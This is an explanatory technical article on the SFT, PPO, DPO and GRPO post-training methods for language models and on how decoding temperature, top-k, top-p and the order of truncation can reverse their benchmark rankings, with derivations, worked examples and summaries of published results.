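# Comparing SFT, PPO, DPO and GRPO fairly: how temperature and other evaluation settings change the ranking

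## What are SFT, PPO, DPO and GRPO, and how are their models scored?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), proximal policy optimization (PPO), direct preference optimization (DPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are four methods of post-training, the training a language model gets after it has learned to continue ordinary text. A test score measures one checkpoint (a saved set of model weights) under particular settings for generating text, but researchers usually credit the score to the training method alone.

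A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. To write a response, software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Post-training changes the probabilities, while the decoding settings determine how the software picks from them. Changing those settings can change how the four methods rank.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides current post-training into SFT, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer. PPO and DPO became known for preference fine-tuning and GRPO for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, though none of them is mathematically limited to those uses. The stages usually run in sequence, so PPO, DPO and GRPO normally start from an SFT checkpoint. A comparison of "SFT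 against PPO" therefore usually compares SFT with SFT plus PPO.

### The four training objectives

SFT is imitation. Its data are demonstrations: prompts paired with responses worth copying. Training raises the probability of each token in the demonstration, given everything before it, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

L_SFT = −(1/|y|) Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, y the example response, |y| its length in tokens, and π the model in training. If the model gives the two tokens of a short response probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is 1.04; certainty on both would bring it to zero. Every token in every demonstration counts equally, and the data contain no bad answers marked as bad. OpenAI's researchers used about 13,000 prompts for this step in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of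 ChatGPT.

PPO, GRPO and DPO start from a different goal, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is a reward, a number that rates response y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and over responses drawn from the model. The second term keeps the model near a reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses drawn from the trained model π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model moves probability onto responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training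 data, and without the penalty the trained model can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

The reward can come from a reward model, a second network that learns to predict human preferences. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the reward model learned to give the better response in each pair a higher score. Reward models are usually trained under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ for a prompt x with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that tasks with a known right answer don't need a reward model. An answer checker, a program that compares the response with the correct result, can supply the reward directly.

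PPO pursues the goal by trial and error. It samples responses from the current model, scores them, updates the model several times on that batch and then samples again. After the first update the batch already comes from a slightly outdated model, and large steps on outdated data can wreck the policy (the name in reinforcement learning for the model that acts). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, deal with this by tracking the ratio ρₜ between the new and the old probability of each token and maximising

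min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ)

averaged over tokens. Aₜ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better than expected the token turned out to be. With ε = 0.2, the best of the three values that Schulman and colleagues tried, a token with a positive advantage earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage earns nothing more once its probability has fallen by 20%. The clip works in one direction only. If an update has moved a token the wrong way, the minimum keeps the full penalty, however far the ratio has gone.

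In PPO, "better than expected" means better than the prediction of a value model, another network that learns alongside the policy to predict the reward still to come. If V(sₜ) is the prediction after the text up to step t, the prediction error at that step is δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). The advantage is a sum of these errors in which later ones count less, Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ and so on, with γ and λ between 0 and 1. In language models, the KL penalty subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from rₜ at each token, and the reward model's score is added at the end of the response.

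The value model is expensive. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek note that it is typically about as large as the policy, and that an accurate forecast at every token is hard to learn when only the last token receives a score. Their alternative is to sample a group of G responses to the same prompt and let the group supply the expectation. The advantage of response i is

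Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁…r_G)) / std(r₁…r_G)

and every token in the response gets that same value. Suppose a checker awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and one response in a group of four is right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With two right out of four, the values are +1 and −1. A rare success thus gets a stronger push than a common one. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes no advantage at all; implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 responses per question.

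The original GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio but moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. The label now covers a family of algorithms. The training recipe in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) has right-or-wrong rewards and a KL penalty, while the one in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) drops the penalty, which leaves no explicit pull towards the reference model. The group-relative advantage and the clipped loss are also separable, and *OR Else* (2026) keeps the advantage but replaces the loss. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, mentioned in that paper's background discussion, corrects a bias in the original objective that can favour longer responses. Results labelled "GRPO" in two papers may therefore come from noticeably different training.

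DPO reaches for the same goal without the trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the model that exactly maximises reward minus β times KL is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses and far too expensive to compute. But the equation also runs backwards, giving the reward in terms of the model: r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss on preference pairs, each with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻:

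L_DPO = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)])

At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3, the bracket becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the largest updates. In the original recipe, people compare responses from the SFT model before DPO training begins, but many users take a public set of pairs instead.

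PPO and DPO share a goal but can produce different models. Xu and colleagues prove that every solution PPO can reach with a learned reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the solutions that DPO can. Their counterexample has three possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and a single preference pair in which the first beats the second. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of those two responses, so it reaches its minimum once the second has probability zero, even if the model now gives 0.1 to the first response and 0.9 to the third, which does not appear in the data. PPO cannot produce this model, because the KL penalty is infinite for using a response to which the reference model gives zero probability. The case is idealised, since real reference models rarely assign a probability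 of exactly zero, but it explains why researchers treat PPO and DPO as competing methods rather than two ways to train the same model.

| Method | Training material | Other models it needs | Samples from the model during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrations | None | No |
| PPO | Prompts, with a reward model or an answer checker | Reference model, value model, any reward model | Yes |
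| GRPO | Prompts, with a reward model or an answer checker | Reference model (absent in some variants), any reward model | Yes, a group for each prompt |
| DPO | Preference pairs | Reference model | No |

### The decoding settings

Before it has probabilities, the model has a raw score zᵢ for each token i in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts scores into probabilities, and the temperature T enters there:

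p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1, these are the probabilities that training shaped. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score. People write it as T = 0, but the formula would then divide by zero, so software usually treats that setting as a special case, as the tutorial *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but outputs on a shared server can still differ between runs because small rounding differences sometimes change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

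Entropy, H = −Σ p(i) log p(i), measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In the table below, a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, has fixed raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, and only the temperature changes. The maximum entropy for three tokens is 1.10.

| Temperature | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) | Entropy | Tokens that top-p keeps at p = 0.85 |
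|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.44 | A |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 | A, B |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.02 | A, B, C |

The last column shows one of the two common truncation rules, which remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales. With k = 2 and T = 1, A and B remain, with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so top-k keeps the same ones at every temperature, and k = 1 is the same as greedy decoding. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. That set depends on temperature if the software applies temperature first, as it does here. With p = 0.85, one token remains at T = 0.5 and all three remain at T = 2.

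Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed top-p because no single k suits every position in a text. A small k makes the writing bland where hundreds of continuations are reasonable, and a large k lets in nonsense where only one or two are. They also wanted to cut off the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together likely enough to derail a passage.

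These effects compound because the model samples a response one token at a time. If a correct answer needs token A ten times in a row, with the same scores each time, its probability is about 1.7% at T = 1 and 24% at T = 0.5. The remaining setting, the output length limit, matters because a response cut off before its final answer normally counts as wrong.

None of the four training formulas includes the temperature used in evaluation. However, PPO and GRPO sample responses during training, so they need their own decoding settings. The DeepSeek team generated its training responses with nucleus sampling and suggested that this simple way of exploring might have limited what the model learned. For PPO and GRPO, temperature and truncation can therefore affect the checkpoint as well as its score.

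### Turning responses into a score

The basic measure for tasks with a checkable answer is pass@1, the chance that a single response is correct. With greedy decoding, pass@1 is the share of problems the model solves in one run. With sampling, evaluators estimate it by averaging correctness over several responses per problem.

Whether an answer counts as correct also depends on the checker. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) asked three models to answer arithmetic problems with only a number, then scored the first integer in each output. "The answer is 106" counted as correct, but a strict checker would have failed it for breaking the instruction. One of the models included extra text in roughly four out of ten replies.

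Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, a paper from OpenAI, set out the standard way to estimate it. Draw n responses to a problem, with n at least k, and count the number c that are correct. Then compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and average over problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of all possible k-response subsets that contain only wrong answers. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are 252 subsets of five, of which 56 avoid both correct responses, and the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate, 0.2, and compute 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, which gives 0.67. Chen and colleagues warn that this is biased. It comes out too low on average for any k above 1, and the error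 shrinks as n grows; they used 200 responses per problem.

Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at k = 5 the first still scores 50% and the second scores 97%. Greedy decoding gives the same response every time, so pass@k then equals pass@1. Extra attempts help only when the responses vary, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the best temperature rises with k. Some papers also report majority voting, which samples k responses and marks only the most common final answer.

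Open-ended tasks, such as giving advice or writing a summary, have no answer to check, so models are usually scored by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. The judge may be a person or another language model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors compared each model with a fixed baseline, the largest SFT model, which the researchers chose because its performance was near the middle of the group. Changing the decoding settings of either the candidate or the baseline can change the win rate. The win rate also depends on who judges. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

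## How can temperature or top-k reverse a ranking?

A model's score under greedy decoding depends only on which answer it ranks first. Under sampling, the score also depends on how much probability the model gives that answer. One model can rank the correct answer first more often than another but give it less probability on average, so the decoding settings can determine which model scores higher.

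### A worked example

In an invented example, two models answer the same questions by sampling a single token for each. Model S ranks the correct answer first more often than model R does, but it spreads its probability widely. Model R puts 95% of its probability on its top-ranked answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

| Model and type of prompt | Share of prompts | Probability of the correct answer | Probabilities of wrong answers |
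|---|---|---|---|
| S, correct answer first | 70% | 0.5 | ten at 0.05 |
| S, wrong answer first | 30% | 0.2 | one at 0.5, six at 0.05 |
| R, correct answer first | 60% | 0.95 | five at 0.01 |
| R, wrong answer first | 40% | 0.02 | one at 0.95, three at 0.01 |

Under greedy decoding, S scores 70% and R scores 60%. At T = 1, accuracy is the average probability of the correct answer, which is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41 for S and 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.578 for R. Changing only the temperature turns S's 10-point lead into a 16.8-point lead for R.

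A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability, then rescales them to sum to 1. Where S ranks the correct answer first, its chance of giving that answer rises from 0.5 to 0.25/(0.25 + 10 × 0.0025), or 0.91. On its other prompts, the chance falls from 0.2 to 0.13. S scores 67.6% overall. R's score barely changes because it had little probability left to shift.

| Settings | S | R | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
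| Greedy (T = 0) | 70.0% | 60.0% | S |
| T = 0.5 | 67.6% | 60.0% | S |
| T = 0.6 | 62.4% | 59.9% | S |
| T = 0.7 | 56.4% | 59.7% | R |
| T = 1 | 41.0% | 57.8% | R |
| T = 1, top-k = 2 | 72.2% | 60.2% | S |
| T = 1, top-k = 4 | 61.3% | 59.0% | S |
| T = 1, top-k = 5 | 57.1% | 58.4% | R |

The ranking reverses at a temperature of about 0.65, so an evaluator who tests at 0.6 ranks S higher, while one who tests at 0.7 ranks R higher. Both temperatures fall within the usual default range of 0.6 to 1.0 given in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026).

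Truncation reverses the order at the same temperature. With k = 2 at T = 1, S samples only from its two most likely answers, and its accuracy rises from 41.0% to 72.2%, which is higher than with greedy decoding. Where S ranks a wrong answer first, the correct one is second and still has a 0.2/0.7, or 29%, chance of being sampled, while greedy decoding would never choose it. Majority voting has a similar effect. Over enough samples at T = 1, the most common answer is the one the model ranks first, so the scores return to 70% and 60%.

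Suppose a paper reports S under greedy decoding and R at T = 1, perhaps because each team used its own defaults. S wins by 12.2 points, but with the settings swapped, R wins by 19. The 12.2 points equal S's 10-point lead under greedy decoding plus the 2.2 points that R loses from sampling. They also equal the 29 points that S gains from greedy decoding minus its 16.8-point deficit at T = 1. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single way to divide the 12.2 points between method and setting. To separate the two effects, an evaluator has to run both models under both settings.

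Real models also differ in how sensitive they are to temperature. La Rosa ran thirteen open-weight models without truncation on 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points and the other seven lost at most 10. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 38% to 5% in one run, while Mistral-7B started at about 30% and lost no more than 10 points, so Mistral-7B ranked higher at T = 1.3. Llama's initial 8-point lead is unreliable with only 50 questions, but the later gap is large enough to trust. The six models that dropped most did so because they ran into the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers.

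Part of this comes from post-training. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model, yet Hermes lost 19 points and Llama lost 38. La Rosa had no series of checkpoints to compare and leaves open which part of post-training made the difference. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) tested models on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, an older exam. At T = 0.6 with top-p = 0.9, Llama-3-70B scored 78.0% before post-training and 78.5% after it. At T = 1 without truncation, the gap grew to about 12 points, with scores of 63.5% before and 75.9% after.

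### How β sets sharpness

Many people expect SFT to produce something like S, and reinforcement learning to produce something like R. There are four arguments for why the methods might differ this way, each part mathematics and part guesswork.

The best-founded one starts from the exact solution to the goal that PPO and DPO share, the reference model multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled. Comparing a response y⁺ that has reward r⁺ with a response y⁻ that has a lower reward r⁻ removes the rescaling constant:

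π\*(y⁺|x) / π\*(y⁻|x) = [π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] · exp((r⁺ − r⁻)/β)

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, call the exponent (r⁺ − r⁻)/β the sharpness factor. Halving β doubles it. Suppose there are only two answers, the reference model gives the correct one a probability of 0.2, and the rewards are 1 and 0. The optimal model then gives the correct answer these probabilities:

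| β | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 31.6% | 40.5% | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 77.3% | 64.9% | 57.6% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.7% |

So β affects both which answer the model prefers and how strongly it prefers it. With β = 1, the reward is too weak to overturn the reference model's preference for the wrong answer, and lowering the temperature makes that answer even more likely. With β = 0.1, temperature hardly matters. The ranking of two PPO checkpoints that differ only in β could therefore change with temperature, even without comparing PPO to another method.

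Lowering the decoding temperature T has partly the same effect as lowering β. Applying temperature T to whole responses from the optimal model gives probabilities proportional to π_ref^(1/T) · exp(r/(βT)). Halving T therefore strengthens the reward term exactly as halving β would, but it also gives more weight to responses that were already likely under the reference model, good or bad. Software applies temperature token by token, which *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) shows is not equivalent to sharpening whole responses.

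These derivations describe the optimal model, not the checkpoint that training produces. PPO and GRPO clip their updates and usually normalise their advantages, so, as Jia and colleagues warn, they need not reach that optimum. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with sharpness factors of 5,000, 2,000 and 200, changing β and the size of the reward together. Accuracy levelled off sooner with larger factors, and the run with a factor of 200 had the lowest final accuracy. But even a factor of 200 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 10⁸⁶, so the three optimal models are the same for practical purposes. The runs must therefore have differed in how training moved towards the optimum.

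The effect on variety is also less certain than the formula suggests. As β approaches zero, the optimal model keeps only the highest-reward responses, in the same relative proportions as the reference model. With right-or-wrong rewards, it would always be correct and could still answer in many ways. Real networks generally can't represent that ideal distribution, however. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small β favours networks that repeat one valid response, because their perfect validity outweighs their distance from the reference model. This prediction is qualitative. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards less variety to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. If that is right, versions of GRPO without a KL penalty lack an important restraint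 on sharpening.

### The spread of SFT's demonstrations

The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the training data. If half the demonstrations for a prompt give answer A, 30% give B and 20% give C, a perfectly fitted SFT model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling at T = 1 reproduces this mixture, while greedy decoding (T = 0) always returns the most common answer. If demonstrators give the right answer 60% of the time for each prompt, the model is therefore right 60% of the time at T = 1 and always right at T = 0.

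This much follows from the loss, but the further claim that SFT checkpoints are more spread out than the others, and so depend more on a low temperature, is a hypothesis with mixed evidence. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token, or the effective number of next tokens the model chooses between. On story-writing prompts, using public checkpoints from one training pipeline, SFT cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO and PPO each lowered it only slightly further, to 2.17. In OLMo-2, another family with public intermediate checkpoints, SFT did most of the narrowing in the 7-billion-parameter model (42.3%, against 20.5% for DPO), but DPO did more in the 13-billion-parameter model (25.6%, against 14.9% for SFT).

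SFT is thus often the stage that narrows a model most. The remaining difference between SFT and PPO or DPO is small per token but compounds over a response. Over 100 tokens, a branching factor of 2.35 gives nearly 3,000 times as many effective continuations as one of 2.17.

An SFT checkpoint can also be less sensitive to sampling settings than one with more elaborate training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was post-trained only with SFT, on responses written by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning. When Yang and colleagues moved from T = 0.6 with top-p = 0.9 to T = 1 without truncation, it lost 6.6 points on the MMLU questions, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose post-training included preference data, lost 12.5. The margins of error are 3 to 5 points, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the derivation, in which SFT copies the spread of its training data, and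 that spread is narrow when a sharp model wrote the data.

### Training at one temperature and testing at another

If PPO or GRPO samples its training responses at temperature T_train, it optimizes the model's average reward at that temperature. When a rare token that ruins a response appears in these samples, it gets a negative advantage and its probability falls. At a low training temperature, or with tight truncation, that token seldom or never appears, so training does little to suppress it.

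A PPO or GRPO checkpoint may do best near its training temperature, but this is a hypothesis. The closest test is in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025). The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter SFT model on mathematics using GRPO without a KL penalty, and repeated one stage of the training at three sampling temperatures. They also scored the SFT model at the same three temperatures. AIME is a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

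| Checkpoint | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, tested at T = 0.6 | 62.0 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 43.8 |
| SFT, tested at T = 0.85 | 62.0 | 46.3 | 48.9 | 44.1 |
| SFT, tested at T = 1.0 | 61.2 | 45.4 | 48.5 | 43.6 |
| GRPO, trained at T = 0.6 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| GRPO, trained at T = 0.85 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
| GRPO, trained at T = 1.0 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 45.7 |

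Liu and colleagues tested the GRPO checkpoints at their default temperature of 0.6, with top-p = 0.95. The best temperature was 0.85 for training and 0.6 for testing. On AIME 2025, GRPO's gain over SFT was 4.0 points after training at 0.6 and 8.4 points after training at 0.85. A comparison of SFT with GRPO that used only one training temperature could therefore misstate GRPO's gain by a factor of two.

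The SFT model doesn't resemble model S much. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 lowered its score by 3 points on AIME 2025 and by less than a point on each of the other tests. The table also lacks the GRPO checkpoints' scores at 0.85 and 1.0, which would test the hypothesis directly. Without them, nobody can tell whether training at T = 1 produced a checkpoint whose score drops less at T = 1.

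Training at a higher temperature does not always leave the model with a flatter output distribution. Liu and colleagues tracked entropy after the temperature adjustment. At a training temperature of 0.6, it started at about 0.15 and stayed below 0.2. At 0.85 it rose from 0.26 to 0.38, but at 1.0 it fell from 0.4 to 0.22. They suspect that the SFT model's poorer samples at T = 1 earned too little reward to sustain exploration. Their rule of thumb is to choose the training temperature that keeps the adjusted entropy near 0.3, which they found by trial.

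### Responses outside DPO's pairs

The three-response counterexample from Xu and colleagues also matters for decoding. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the rejected second response has probability zero, no matter how the remaining probability is split between the preferred first response and the third response, which is not in the preference data.

Two models can both reach this minimum with different probabilities for the three responses, such as 0.6, 0 and 0.4 for model A and 0.1, 0 and 0.9 for model B. If the first response is good and the third is bad, model A gives the good response 60% of the time at T = 1 and always under greedy decoding. Model B gives it 10% of the time at T = 1 and never under greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature therefore improves model A's output and worsens model B's, even though both models have the same DPO loss.

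That derivation uses a constructed case. Real DPO checkpoints may also put extra probability on unseen responses, and so react differently to temperature, but this is a hypothesis. Xu and colleagues give it some support with a toy problem that uses eight prompts, eight responses and small networks, in which DPO raised the probability of one response outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low because it sampled responses during training and applied the KL penalty to them. Whether the same happens in full-size language models is an empirical question. Xu and colleagues have results on it, as do Rafailov and colleagues, who measured DPO and PPO across sampling temperatures.

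### Why long outputs magnify small differences

In the worked example, a single draw decided each answer. A real response may take thousands of draws, so even a small chance of a ruinous error at each one adds up. If a model has a 0.1% chance of such an error at every token, it completes a 1,000-token response without one with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. A model with a 0.01% chance does so 90% of the time. Over ten tokens, the same two models would succeed 99.0% and 99.9% of the time, so a short test would barely distinguish them. The calculation assumes that the risks are independent and that the model never recovers from an error, so it overstates the damage for models that correct their own mistakes.

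This risk rises abruptly with temperature. Suppose one sensible token has a raw score 18 higher than each of 100,000 nonsensical ones. At T = 1, the nonsensical tokens together have 0.15% of the probability. At T = 1.5 they have 38%, and at T = 2 they have 93%. A model that scored the nonsensical tokens slightly lower would fail at a higher temperature, but just as suddenly. La Rosa tested three models at temperatures up to T = 2 and found that each collapsed at a lower temperature on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with responses about half as long. Response length may not fully explain this, because the tasks also differ in other ways.

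Coding agents provide more direct evidence because they work by issuing computer commands, which one stray character or broken quotation mark is enough to spoil. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, a November 2026 sweep of 29 open-weight models, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues counted the malformed commands from agents built on Qwen3.5 models. At T = 1.5, the agents averaged 15 malformed commands per task with top-k = 50 and 6.6 with top-p = 0.9. They averaged 0.08 with top-nσ, a newer rule that keeps only tokens whose raw scores lie within n standard deviations of the highest.

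A very low temperature can also hurt performance on long outputs, because greedy decoding can fall into loops. On competition mathematics, six reasoning models tested by Roush and colleagues scored 30.6% with greedy decoding. With top-p = 0.95, they scored 42.4% at T = 0.6, 37.5% at T = 1 and 27.4% at T = 1.3. For long reasoning, greedy decoding favours whichever model loops less, even though it is often treated as a neutral way to compare two models.

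### Temperature before or after truncation

Two programs with the same temperature and top-p settings can sample differently if they apply them in a different order. Software can divide the scores by the temperature and then truncate, or truncate first and apply the temperature to the remaining tokens. Roush and colleagues report that Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first by default, and that llama.cpp truncates first.

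The order doesn't affect top-k, which keeps the same tokens at every temperature, but it does affect top-p. Take again the tokens A, B and C, with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, and p = 0.85.

| Temperature | Temperature first: tokens kept | p(A) | Truncation first: tokens kept | p(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 1.00 | A, B | 0.88 |
| 1 | A, B | 0.73 | A, B | 0.73 |
| 2 | A, B, C | 0.51 | A, B | 0.62 |

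Applying temperature before top-p, rather than after it, keeps fewer tokens when T is below 1 and more when T is above 1. With a full vocabulary, the increase above T = 1 is extreme. In the earlier example of one sensible token and 100,000 nonsensical ones, top-p = 0.9 keeps one token at T = 1 and about 89,000 at T = 2. Roush and colleagues found a similar increase across ten models, with the median number of tokens kept by top-p = 0.9 rising from 2 to about 90,000.

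They then tested whether the order was the cause by choosing the candidate tokens at T = 1 and applying the higher temperature only within that set. Another language model graded long stories from four models on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Truncation rule | T = 1 | T = 2, temperature first | T = 2, truncation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p = 0.9 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Top-k = 50 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Min-p = 0.1 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

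Min-p keeps every token that is at least a fixed fraction as likely as the top one, here a tenth. Truncating before applying temperature fully restored min-p's performance and partly restored top-p's. As expected, it didn't help top-k, which keeps about 50 tokens in either order, even at steps where only one makes sense. On structured tasks scored by fixed rules, truncating first raised the score for top-p = 0.95 from 1% to 25% at T = 1.5.

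The order of temperature and truncation matters much less at everyday temperatures. La Rosa reversed the order for top-p and min-p at T = 0.7 and T = 1.0, and accuracy changed by at most 4 points. The two orders are mathematically identical at T = 1.0, so any difference there is sampling noise. The order is therefore a minor concern for most published comparisons, but it becomes a serious one when researchers raise the temperature above 1 to get more varied samples.

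Even identical software and settings can affect models differently. Roush and colleagues found that at T = 1.5, with temperature applied first, top-p = 0.9 let through a median of 28,000 to 143,000 tokens per step in three models, but a median of one token in Google's Gemma-4-31B. They suspect the cause is a design feature that caps Gemma's raw scores and keeps the distribution peaked, though they did not test this separately.

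## How do SFT, PPO and DPO rank on open-ended tasks as temperature changes?

The 2023 paper that introduced DPO included a temperature sweep, in which DPO outscored PPO and its score fell less as the temperature rose. Later sweeps with other checkpoints have reproduced some parts of that result and contradicted others.

### The 2023 DPO experiments

Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, an older six-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts. They started from a public SFT checkpoint fine-tuned on human-written summaries, and trained it further with DPO and with PPO. GPT-4 then compared the summaries each model generated at temperatures from 0 to 1 with human-written summaries of the same posts.

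DPO won about 61% of these comparisons at T = 0, and PPO won 57% at the same temperature, which was its best. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, before any fine-tuning on summaries, while DPO's was much more stable. DPO's lead was therefore modest at T = 0 and much larger at high temperatures. The researchers barely tuned DPO's β, which they set to 0.5 for this task, so DPO's score may be an underestimate. Further SFT on only the preferred summary from each pair did not significantly improve on the SFT starting point.

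The PPO checkpoint was more sensitive to temperature here, although many people would expect it to behave like the sharp model R in the worked example. Rafailov and colleagues report the fall in its performance but did not test what caused it.

Twenty-five volunteers, mostly Stanford students, each judged 25 pairs of summaries to check GPT-4's judgments against people's. One summary in each pair came from PPO at T = 0.

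| Model and temperature | Human judgments | Win rate against PPO at T = 0 (humans) | Same, GPT-4 asked for concise summaries | Same, GPT-4 with a simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, T = 0.25 | 272 | 58% | 54% | 47% |
| SFT, T = 0.25 | 122 | 43% | 32% | 27% |
| PPO, T = 1 | 199 | 17% | 12% | 13% |

The same PPO checkpoint ranks above or below SFT depending on its temperature. At T = 0, it beats SFT 57% to 43%. At T = 1, it beats its own T = 0 output only 17% of the time, while SFT beats that same output 43% of the time.

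Nobody compared SFT with PPO at T = 1 directly, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate. Against their common opponent, SFT's odds are 0.43/0.57, or 0.75, and PPO's at T = 1 are 0.17/0.83, or 0.20. The estimated chance that people prefer the SFT summary is then 0.75/(0.75 + 0.20), or about 79%. By the same calculation, DPO's win rate against PPO rises from 58% to about 87% if PPO runs at T = 1 instead of T = 0. The gap a paper reports between DPO and PPO therefore depends heavily on the temperature it uses for PPO.

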